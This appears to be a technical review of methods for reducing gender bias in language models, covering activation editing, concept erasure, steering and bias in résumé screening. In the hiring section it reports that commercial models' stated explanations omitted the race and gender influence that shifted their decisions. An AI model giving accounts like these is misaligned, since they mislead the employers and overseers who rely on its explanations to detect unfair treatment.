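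$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{with}} - \gamma\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

and picks the next word from the 20 that originally scored highest. When $\gamma$ is 1, the formula just gives the scores without the suspect text, and larger values push past them. The more elaborate method makes a larger correction to words that are related in meaning to the suspect text.

On StereoSet, the elaborate method reduced the share of stereotypical answers from 61% to 23% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper reports a reduction of 62% to 70% on every dataset, but its own figures for BBQ fell from 72.4% to 55.6%, a reduction of only 23%. Deleting the suspect text worked better on StereoSet, leaving 18.5% stereotypical answers for Llama and 16.8% for Qwen. But deletion isn't always possible, since an employer can't remove a candidate's work history just because it hints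 at gender.

Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, describe a system that rewrites job advertisements with GPT-2 and runs a simulated recruitment engine to see which candidates match the new text. The system then learns to raise the probability of words that bring the mix of genders and locations among those candidates closer to a target. This bases the correction on how opportunities are allocated, but someone has to choose the target.

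Xia argues for adjusting final scores partly because editing hidden layers made the text break down, and 97% of the outputs weren't one of the three permitted answers. Xia attributes this to a conflict with the models' safety training.

The experiment is too narrow to support a general claim. It tested one kind of edit at one layer, using the average difference between activations for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical prompts. It multiplied this difference by 1, 2, 5 or 10, and a smaller multiplier might have worked. It also didn't include a model without safety training, which would have helped to test the proposed cause.

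Results for older methods also suggest that the damage depends on the edit. In the comparison by Parihar and colleagues, a representation edit called INLP gave BERT a stereotype score of 49 and a language score of 50. A stereotype score near 50 would normally indicate little bias, but a model choosing at random would also score about 50 on both measures. Another edit, SENT-DEBIAS, kept the language score at 84 but left the stereotype score almost unchanged at 59. MABEL, a training method, lowered the language score to 52. Internal edits therefore don't always cause serious damage, and training can cause it too, but BERT is too different from a modern assistant for these results to settle the matter for newer models.

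### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Data | Computing cost | Sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped text | Weights | Ordinary text and a list of gendered words | Further training | Unnatural swaps harm the model's language |
| Preference training | Weights | Pairs of answers, about 8,000 in GenderAlign | Two consumer graphics cards in GenderAlign | Pairs must suit the task |
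| Anti-bias instruction | Prompt only | None | Very low, or extra runs if the model revises its answer or prompt | High |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Prompt only | None | Longer outputs | High |
| Learned prefix | Weights for training, input vectors for use | Prompts and a less biased model to imitate | 1.7 hours of training and 2.5% more computing in use, measured on a toxicity task | Can fail on unfamiliar prompts |
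| Final-score adjustment | Next-word scores, plus activations for the elaborate method | None, but someone must identify the suspect text | Two runs of the model | Depends on which text is removed |

Prompting is the natural first choice for a company that uses a closed model, and it is so easy to try that anyone proposing an internal edit should compare the edit with several carefully worded prompts. For a developer with access to the weights, preference training is also a strong alternative to internal editing, since it needs only modest equipment and adds no computation when the model is in use. Preference training had a weak effect on pronouns in GenderAlign, so the most obvious room for improvement is in the stereotype pattern itself.

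## How can a model's internal representation of gender be edited?

All of these edits use a formula to change an activation, and the rest of the model continues its calculation from the changed version. Researchers have revised the formulas several times, usually because an earlier one left gender readable from the activation or damaged other information.

Suppose that an activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. The gender coordinate averages 3 in texts about women and 1 in texts about men. The occupation coordinate is 4 in texts about nurses and 0 in texts about mechanics. A quarter of the texts about each gender are about nurses, so the occupation coordinate averages 1 for both. The group means are therefore

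$$\mu_F = (3, 1), \qquad \mu_M = (1, 1)$$

Their difference is (2, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the gender direction $g = (1, 0)$. The midpoint between the groups along $g$ is 2. The activation to edit is $h = (2.8, 4)$, from a text about a nurse.

### Projecting a direction out of word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, edited the older kind of system, which gives each word one fixed vector, in this case 300 numbers learned from Google News text. They found the gender line from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", much as An and colleagues later did. "Nurse" and "receptionist" were near its female end, and "captain" and "architect" were near its male end.

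Their "neutralise" step removes a word's position on the line and rescales what is left to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Without the rescaling, the example becomes (2.8, 4) − 2.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The step skips words that are gendered by definition, such as "businesswoman".

Neutralising "babysit" does not make it equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words also differ in other ways. An "equalise" step deals with this. If $\nu$ is the average of the two words after removing its gender component, the new vectors are

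$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \lVert\nu\rVert^2}\; g$$

The pair now differs only along the gender direction, and every neutral word is equally far from both. However, "grandfather" also loses meanings that "grandmother" lacks, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues also offer a softer version with a setting that balances reducing bias against keeping such meanings.

This method relies on word pairs chosen by people, so it can miss other directions that encode gender. After *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removed ten hand-picked directions, a linear classifier could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy.

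### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel and colleagues let classifiers find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It scores each vector $x$ by $w \cdot x$, plus a constant.
2. Multiply every vector by $P = I - \dfrac{w w^{\top}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$, which deletes its component along $w$. The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
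3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

Ten directions found this way reduced the accuracy on words to 54.4%.

Each round deletes a dimension and anything else it encoded. The researchers used 35 rounds for word vectors and 300 classifiers for the model BERT's representations of biographies. In the two-dimensional example, a classifier that uses only the gender coordinate would be enough, and INLP would stop at (0, 4). But if more of the women than the men were nurses, INLP could need a second round, which would delete everything that was left. Such losses may help explain why INLP reduced BERT to chance on the language test described by Parihar and colleagues.

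INLP can also make gender undetectable across a whole dataset while leaving it detectable within a single profession, such as nursing. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. After the projection, they retrained the final layer, which predicts a person's profession, because it had learned to use the original vectors.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the group means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP's many rounds did. The single projection also changed the relations between other words less.

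### Why equal means defeat linear classifiers

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can't learn to predict a property if and only if the average activation is the same in every group. This is why one projection can be enough to prevent this kind of prediction.

A linear classifier gives an activation the score $w \cdot h + b$. If the group means are equal, the average score is the same for women and men, whatever $w$ is. Training minimises an average loss, and the usual losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Therefore no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that gives every text this shared average score, which carries no information about gender.

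Now suppose that the means differ. If we take the classifier that gives every text the best constant score and move $w$ slightly towards $\mu_F - \mu_M$, the scores of texts about women rise on average relative to those of texts about men. A small enough change reduces the loss.

Giving men and women the same average defeats linear classifiers trained in the ordinary way, but a linear rule that predicts gender can still exist. Suppose every man is at 1 on some line, while two-thirds of the women are at 0 and the rest are at 3. Both groups average 1, yet a rule that labels everyone below 0.5 a woman is right about all the men and two-thirds of the women. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because its loss function measures something slightly different from the number of correct labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about rankings, that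 a linear score can still be informative when the groups' means are equal.

Many edits make the means equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that changes the activations least on average. An affine edit multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. With $\mu$ as the overall mean, $\delta = \mu_F - \mu_M$, and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, the formula for two groups simplifies to

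$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

provided that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. The fraction measures how far the activation lies towards the female side, after allowing for what its other coordinates would predict. The edit then moves the activation along the difference of means by that amount.

If the two groups are the same size and the coordinates are uncorrelated, $\mu$ is (2, 1), the fraction is 0.4, and the result is (2.8, 4) − 0.4 × (2, 0) = (2, 4).

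The result is different when the two coordinates are correlated. An and colleagues found that mentioning "nurse" moved a name towards the female end of the gender line. Suppose that, for both women and men, the gender coordinate is 0.8 higher in texts about nurses than in texts about mechanics. Its average over both genders is then 2.6 for nurses and 1.8 for mechanics. LEACE moves the example only to (2.6, 4) and every text about a mechanic to (1.8, 0). The averages for women and men are now equal, but nurses are still closer to the female end than mechanics are.

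This could suit a hiring tool, which should treat a woman and a man in the same occupation alike. It would suit a prompt such as "The nurse said that" less well, because the bias there is the association between the occupation and a gender. LEACE removes the differences between the groups in its training labels, so the labels have to match the bias a developer wants to reduce.

Belrose and colleagues also use LEACE at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations at the next, so they fit the edits in order, from the first layer to the last, each on activations that the earlier edits have changed. This would have been impractical with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions to hide parts of speech at a single layer, compared with 17 for LEACE.

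Equal means offer no protection against classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP to neural classifiers. If $f(h)$ is the classifier's log-odds that a text is about a woman, each step computes

$$h' = h - \frac{f(h)}{\lVert\nabla f(h)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(h)$$

where $\nabla f(h)$ is the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest. This moves each activation towards the point where the classifier is undecided. The step protects against the classifier used, but another might still succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

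### When the occupation gives away the gender

Even a successful edit along $g$ can leave information about gender in the occupation coordinate. Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of résumés from women and men, and half of the women but a quarter of the men are nurses. The means are now (3, 2) for women and (1, 1) for men. If the edit sets the gender coordinate to 2 for everyone, nurses still have an occupation coordinate of 4 and mechanics 0. Two-thirds of the nurses are women, so a classifier can use the occupation coordinate to predict gender.

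Fitting LEACE to these résumés would remove that clue, but only by moving activations along (2, 1) and so altering the occupation coordinate too. He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that an edit gives women and men the same mean within each occupation, $m_N$ for nurses and $m_K$ for mechanics. If $\pi_F$ and $\pi_M$ are the shares of women and men who are nurses, the overall difference between the genders is

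$$(\pi_F - \pi_M)(m_N - m_K)$$

In this example, that equals 0.25 × ($m_N - m_K$). It is zero only if nurses and mechanics have the same average activation, and then a linear classifier can no longer learn to tell the occupations apart. A developer therefore has to choose between hiding gender overall and hiding it within each occupation.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes the difference between groups within each category. They designed it for medical images, with diagnoses as the categories, but the algebra is the same for occupations. A hiring tool has to distinguish nurses from people in other occupations, so hiding gender within each occupation seems the better aim for it. This version needs labels for both gender and occupation.

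### Adding a vector while the model runs

Early edits mostly changed fixed vectors for words or whole biographies. When a model generates text, the edit has to be applied as the model computes each new token. The simplest such edit is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal representation.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, describe the usual recipe. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, averages the activations for each set at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other. With $u$ as this difference and $c$ as the strength, the edit is

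$$h' = h + c\,u$$

If the researcher scales $u$ to length 1, a strength of −1 turns (2.8, 4) into (1.8, 4). Without scaling, $u$ is (2, 0), and the same strength gives (0.8, 4). A strength is therefore hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know the length of $u$.

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it preserves the differences between them. The group means in the example move from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, and are still 2 apart. The activations for texts about nurses and mechanics also stay as far apart as before. At the edited layer, steering can therefore shift the overall skew but can't remove the stereotype pattern. Later layers, however, may turn the same shift into different changes for different occupations.

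*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) considers adding the vector only to texts from one group. It proves that the smallest affine edit that gives this group the other group's mean is to add the other group's mean minus its own. For texts about women, the vector is (−2, 0), and the example becomes (0.8, 4). The result is closer to the male average than to a neutral point, and the program has to know which texts are about women.

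Equal means can still leave the groups with different spreads. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second formula that also matches the covariances. For a single coordinate with standard deviations $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_M$, it reduces to

$$h' = \mu_M + \frac{\sigma_M}{\sigma_F}(h - \mu_F)$$

If men's texts are half as spread out as women's, the gender coordinate of 2.8 becomes 1 + 0.5 × (2.8 − 3) = 0.9. Matching the spread also makes activations cluster less by gender.

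Cyberey and colleagues instead make the size of the edit depend on the activation. With $v$ as a gender vector of length 1, they compute

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

The farther an activation is from zero on the gender line, the more the edit moves it, so the program can apply the edit without first identifying the gender. A strength of −1 removes the gender coordinate completely.

They also find $v$ without gender labels. For each prompt, they subtract the probability that the next token is a male word from the probability that it is a female word. Prompts with a difference above 0.05 form the female set, those below −0.05 form the male set, and the rest are neutral. They then subtract the average neutral activation from the activations in the female and male sets, and give prompts with larger differences more weight. The vector therefore depends on what the model is likely to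 write next instead of on what the text is about, as it would with labels.

### Zeroing a direction or moving to its midpoint

Setting the strength to −1 in the formula of Cyberey and colleagues gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot g)\,g$$

This is the neutralise step without the rescaling, and it again turns the example into (0, 4). It makes the two groups' means equal in the example, but 0 is an arbitrary value to set them to.

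| Edit | Result | Distance moved | New gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | (0, 4) | 2.8 | Below the male mean of 1 |
| Steering by −1 | (1.8, 4) | 1.0 | Slightly nearer the male mean |
| Affine concept editing | (2, 4) | 0.8 | Midway between the means |

Zeroing moves the activation furthest because both groups lie on the same side of zero. It puts the gender coordinate one unit beyond the male average, in a range that the later layers may rarely have received in training. If the groups had been centred on −1 and 1, zero would have been the midpoint and zeroing would not have caused this problem.

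*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) makes the assumption explicit by proving that zeroing the difference of means is the same as LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variances. The example doesn't meet the first condition because its overall mean is (2, 1).

They also analyse reflection, which doubles the subtraction to swap one concept for its opposite. Reflecting the example around zero gives (−2.8, 4), but reflecting it around the midpoint gives (1.2, 4), which is as far on the male side as the original was on the female side. A developer can build these kinds of edits into the model's weights, so they add no computation when the model is in use.

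Affine concept editing replaces zero with a position measured from the groups. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, introduced it to control whether models refuse requests. Applied to gender, their formula is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot g)\,g + \big[(1 - \alpha)(\mu_M \cdot g) + \alpha(\mu_F \cdot g)\big]\,g$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 moves the activation to the male mean along the direction, setting it to 1 moves the activation to the female mean, and 0.5 gives the midpoint. A given $\alpha$ therefore puts every activation at the same position along the direction, whereas zeroing leads to an unpredictable amount of the behaviour.

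Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, use the midpoint to reduce bias in hiring. They chose it after zeroing had left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. At each layer, their procedure is as follows:

1. Average the activations over all tokens in texts that signal each gender.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives $u$.
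3. Find the midpoint between the group means along $u$: $b = \frac{1}{2}(\mu_F \cdot u + \mu_M \cdot u)$.
4. While the model runs, replace each activation with $h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$.

In the example, $u$ is (1, 0) and $b$ is 2, so the edit subtracts 0.8 from the gender coordinate and gives (2, 4). The edit also sets the gender coordinate of every other activation to 2, which removes differences along this line between occupations as well as between women and men.

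Dividing by the standard deviations reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general ability, but it can make $u$ point in a different direction from the difference of means. For example, if the means differed by (2, 1) and the standard deviations were 1 and 2, $u$ would point along (2, 0.5). The edited groups would still have slightly different means, so the guarantee behind LEACE would not hold.

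Karvonen and Marks subtract the corrections for race and gender in the same step. If the lines for race and gender are not at right angles, each correction also shifts the activation along the other line, so the activation does not end up exactly at the midpoint of either.

### Editing only when a detector finds bias

The previous edits change every activation, including those that would have led to an unbiased answer. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, add a detector that decides whether to steer. It is a linear classifier that estimates the probability that the model is about to answer without bias:

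$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. If $\hat{y}$ is below 0.5, the program adds a steering vector; otherwise it leaves the activation alone.

The researchers trained the detector on 58,492 questions from the bias test BBQ and 10,266 general-knowledge questions. They computed the vector from 110 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same question, but one ends with a stereotypical answer and the other with an unbiased one. The vector is the average activation for the unbiased prompts minus the average for the stereotypical ones. It represents a difference between biased and unbiased answers across eleven categories of bias, so it is not specific to gender.

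A detector could also control an edit along a gender direction. Suppose it triggers a shift of −1 whenever the gender coordinate is above 2.5. The example moves to (1.8, 4). Two nearly identical résumés with gender coordinates of 2.4 and 2.6 would end up at 2.4 and 1.6. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.8 and changes sign, so an all-or-nothing edit can create a difference between résumés that the model would otherwise have treated almost alike. A correction that grows gradually with the detector's score would avoid this jump.

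### Changing features and neurons

A direction based on group averages can mix gender with anything else that differs between the groups. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these components. It is a second network that converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. *SteerRM* (2026) gives the usual training objective:

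$$L = \lVert h - \text{Dec}(f) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total size of the features, so the network learns to use few of them. A common variant keeps only the $k$ largest features and sets the rest to zero. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses this variant to capture patterns related to gender and profession.

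To find the features to edit, *SteerRM* compares paired texts that differ only in the unwanted property. There the property is the format or style of an answer, but pairs could also differ in gender. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, gives a general formula for changing a chosen feature:

$$f'_j = m_j f_j + c_j$$

The other features stay the same, and the decoder turns the new list back into an activation. Setting $m_j$ to 0 clamps the feature, fixing its value at $c_j$ whatever the text.

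Switching off a feature for one gender gives a neutral representation only if the decoder's default without that feature is neutral. Suppose the decoder starts from (1, 0) and adds 1.8 times a "female" feature pointing along (1, 0) and 4 times a "nursing" feature pointing along (0, 1), which gives (2.8, 4). Clamping the female feature to 1 gives (2, 4), while clamping it to 0 gives (1, 4), which has the gender coordinate of an average text about a man.

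The autoencoder also rebuilds activations imperfectly. If it turned (2.8, 4) into (2.7, 3.9), the activation would change even if no feature were edited. A program can avoid this by adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation.

Changing single neurons avoids the need for a second network. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer calculates on the way to its update. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, look for neurons associated with feminine, masculine or gender-neutral wording. For each neuron and category, they compare texts in that category with all the others. One of their three measures is the difference in average activity relative to its spread:

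$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{category}} - \mu_{\text{others}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{category}} + \sigma^2_{\text{others}})/2}}$$

The other two measures compare how often the neuron is positive and how large the difference is relative to its usual activity. The researchers combine all three into a score and select neurons that clearly favour one category. To make the model write in a gender-neutral way, for example, they switch off the feminine and masculine neurons and leave the neutral ones active. Including a neutral category also lets them study wording such as "they", which a line between female and male averages doesn't represent separately.

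Neurons are convenient to edit, but a model does not necessarily store gender in only a few of them. If the gender coordinate were a single neuron, switching it off would be the same as zeroing the direction. But if gender were spread equally over two neurons, so that the groups differed by (1, 1), switching off one would leave a difference of (0, 1). It would also remove anything else that neuron contributed.

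### The choices left open

The formulas don't settle which texts to learn from, where to edit or how strongly. Four research groups made quite different choices:

| Study | Examples | Layers | Tokens | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberey and colleagues | 800 prompts per gender, plus neutral ones | One, chosen by how well it separates the genders | All | Proportional to the gender coordinate |
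| Karvonen and Marks | Invented decision scenarios with stated or implied gender | All | All | Whatever reaches the midpoint |
| Li and colleagues | 110 pairs for the vector, about 69,000 questions for the detector | One near the middle | Last | The whole vector or nothing |
| You and colleagues | Up to 6,880 training sentences per category | Wherever the selected neurons are, mostly the first few | All during writing | On or off |

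The examples determine both the direction and the neutral point. Suppose a developer measures a midpoint of 2 on short invented scenarios, but the averages on real résumés are 4 for women and 2 for men. The edit would then move every candidate to the male average instead of the résumés' midpoint of 3. Cyberey and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved from one task to another, and corrected it by subtracting the average activation of a sample from the new task. The developer needs such a sample to make this correction, and has to update it if the texts change.

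The choices of layer and tokens affect each other. If only the last token is edited, later layers can still draw on gender information from earlier tokens, such as a name at the top of a résumé. Editing all the tokens at one layer prevents this, but later layers can still use traces of gender that lie off the edited direction. Editing every layer protects better against this, but is also more likely to damage something else in the model.

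With steering, the developer also has to choose a strength by trial and error. Affine concept editing replaces the strength with a target, but the developer still has to choose that target. For example, if the representations of texts that mention no gender averaged 1.4 on the gender line, moving them to the midpoint, 2, would make them more female.

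## What have these edits achieved on occupations and hiring?

Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that an internal edit can reduce bias in hiring. They applied affine concept editing to four open models that were screening real résumés, and it cut the average gender gap in interview rates to 2.4 percentage points or less. Other researchers have mostly tested edits on pronouns, photographs and benchmark questions. Those edits tend to reduce bias substantially only when the test resembles the data used to create the edit.

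### How realistic details brought the bias back

Anti-bias prompts had worked well in earlier hiring tests, and Karvonen and Marks began by repeating one of those tests. They told each model that it was screening candidates, gave it an IT worker's résumé and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering an interview. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to signal a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. The prompt also included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on fair hiring.

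In this simple setting, the four open models had average racial gaps of at most 2 points and average gender gaps below 1 point. GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 3.8 points higher for women than for men.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from the careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from about 2 points to nearly 12. The gender gaps were mostly smaller, with women's interview rates higher than men's by 6.8 points for Mistral Small, 6.1 for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever the added details produced a clear bias, it favoured Black and female candidates.

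Meta's careers page praises diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour these groups. When Karvonen and Marks deleted that part of the text, the bias in the three commercial models stayed about the same size. The bias also appeared when Karvonen and Marks used a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

Asking the commercial models to briefly explain their decisions before answering removed most of the bias, although GPT-4o still favoured women by about 4 points. The bias returned when the researchers added a rule to interview only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Gemini and GPT-4o then favoured women by nearly 8 points on average. With one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 35% of the women and 22% of the men.

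The researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning for 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. It noted a military background and a dated format for both, but treated them as minor for Williams and decisive for Baker. Each explanation seems reasonable by itself, so an employer who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

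### Hiring decisions after the edit

Karvonen and Marks learned their race and gender directions from 116 short scenarios, written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring and lending. Some of the scenarios shared a subject with the test, but the test used real résumés and much longer prompts, which made it a harder test of generalisation than most of the other studies attempted. In earlier research, Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan roughly halved racial bias in two small models by editing their activations, but that edit generalised poorly to differently worded prompts.

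The paper's main figures show racial bias, but its appendices give the results for gender. The table averages the gender results over the four anti-bias instructions. Each number is the interview rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model favoured men.

| Model | Simple test | Meta details | Meta details, edited | General Motors details and top-10% rule | Same, edited |
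|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The edit reduced every gap larger than 1 point. The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompts, so the experiment measures what editing adds to prompting, not how well editing works alone. The researchers couldn't test the edit on the commercial models because it requires access to the activations.

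The edit worked less well in some cases than the averages suggest. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, it increased Gemma-3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With the longest instruction, it changed a 0.5-point preference for women into a 3.2-point preference for men. These two results partly cancel out in the average, but an employer would normally use only one instruction. Chance may explain some of the difference, since each rate comes from only 222 decisions and a 5.4-point gap is 12 acceptances.

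The edit also reduced bias when the résumé signalled race indirectly. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a university's alumni group. Before the edit, Mistral Small favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over members from Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After the edit, it favoured the Georgetown and Emory members by 1 point. They didn't run a similar test for gender, for example with a women's college. Such a test would be valuable because the PNAS audit found that a résumé's writing style can reveal gender even without a name.

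### General ability and acceptance rates

Karvonen and Marks measured how their edits affected general ability using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. They suggest that the Gemma-3 models may be more sensitive to the edits because their activations contain unusually large values.

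The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple test, no model's overall acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 percentage points. With the Meta details, Mistral Small's rate fell from 40% to 33%, while Gemma-3 12B's rose from 54% to 67%.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these larger changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted about 67% of both. If the edit had only removed the racial gap, the new rate should have been between the two old ones, so the edit also made the model more lenient.

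When told to accept roughly the top 10% of applicants, Gemma-3 12B accepted 59% before the edit and 74% after it. A small gap between groups therefore does not show that the model is choosing suitable candidates.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't simulate a full hiring process and that their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders. They aimed to remove the influence of race and gender on decisions, and say an edited model may still associate nursing with women.

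Another limitation is that all the résumés came from IT, so the experiment can show whether a model favours women for IT jobs, but not whether the edit would remove stereotyping across occupations.

### Choosing between a man and a woman in photographs

Direct Steering Optimization covers many occupations, but its hiring test uses photographs instead of résumés. As *DSO* (2025) describes, the researchers showed models pictures of a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked which of them to hire for it. Suppose that a model makes the stereotypical choice in a share $p$ of the cases for some occupation. The gap for that occupation is

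$$|p - (1-p)| = |2p - 1|$$

so a model that chooses the stereotypical gender 65% of the time has a gap of 30%. The bias score is the average gap across occupations. Because each gap counts as positive, opposite preferences in different occupations can't cancel out.

Gemma-3 12B had an average gap within occupations of 36.7%, although its stereotypical choices outnumbered its anti-stereotypical ones by only 0.8 percentage points overall. The overall figure alone would make the model look almost unbiased.

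The method scales and shifts activations by amounts learned through reinforcement learning on 600 examples. During training, the model gains a point for choosing the gender it chooses less often for an occupation and loses a point for choosing the other. If $p$ is the probability that it chooses one of the two genders, its average reward is $-|2p-1|$. Increasing the reward therefore narrows the gap between the two genders, which is the same quantity that the test measures.

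The table gives the bias scores for hiring on one of two image collections. The other two steering methods are contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts, and inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers selected attention heads.

| Model | No mitigation | Anti-bias prompt | CAA | ITI | DSO at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
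| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.2 | 31.9 | 29.3 | 19.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.9 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 28.8 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 65.4 | 37.1 | 19.8 |
| Llama 11B | 19.7 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 9.0 |

*DSO* reduced the gap in all five models, by between 46% and 62%. CAA widened it in three of them, nearly doubling it in Gemma-3 12B. This may be because a uniform push towards one gender widens the gap in occupations where the model already favours that gender.

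The edits that reduced bias sometimes also made models much less accurate at recognising occupations. The researchers tested this by asking models which of two people in different occupations had a given job. In the hiring experiment, accuracy fell from 95% to 86% for Llama but by less than 4 points for the others. In a separate experiment on the second image collection, which used the same kind of edit to reduce bias in identifying occupations, accuracy fell from 92% to 69% for Gemma-3 4B and from 97% to 73% for Gemma-3 12B. A weaker edit avoided most of Gemma-3 4B's loss but lowered its bias score only from 33.9% to 30.5%.

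Hiring results on the second collection were also weaker. The score for Gemma-3 12B fell only from 42.7% to 34.3%. For Llama, the anti-bias prompt reduced bias more than DSO did, but it also lowered accuracy more.

### Pronouns and job titles

Cyberey and colleagues tested their gender vectors on eight open models with 1.8 to 13 billion weights. Each model had to name the gender of the person in a sentence. The bias score is a kind of average difference between the probabilities of female and male words. It is 0 if the two are always equal and 1 if the model is always certain of one of them. Editing reduced the score in all eight models, but by very different amounts.

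| Model | No edit | Ordinary difference of averages | Cyberey and colleagues' vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

These results show that the vectors can change what a model writes about gender, but they are weak evidence that the vectors reduce stereotyping. The test sentences came from the same dataset as the tuning sentences, though the instructions were worded differently. The researchers replaced gendered words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset. If a sentence contains "she", a model that confidently answers "female" is right, but the answer still raises its bias score. An edit can therefore lower the score partly by making the model ignore gendered words in the sentence.

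Two further tests were less like the tuning data. In one, a model filled in the missing pronoun in sentences about, for example, a surgeon reassuring a patient. For Qwen 1.8B, an activation's position along the vector correlated at 0.82 with the bias in the model's pronouns, so the vector still captured something relevant. But with the unadjusted edit, the model still favoured male pronouns too much in many sentences, and making the edit 50% stronger didn't help. The edit worked better after the researchers re-centred the activations on a third of the new sentences.

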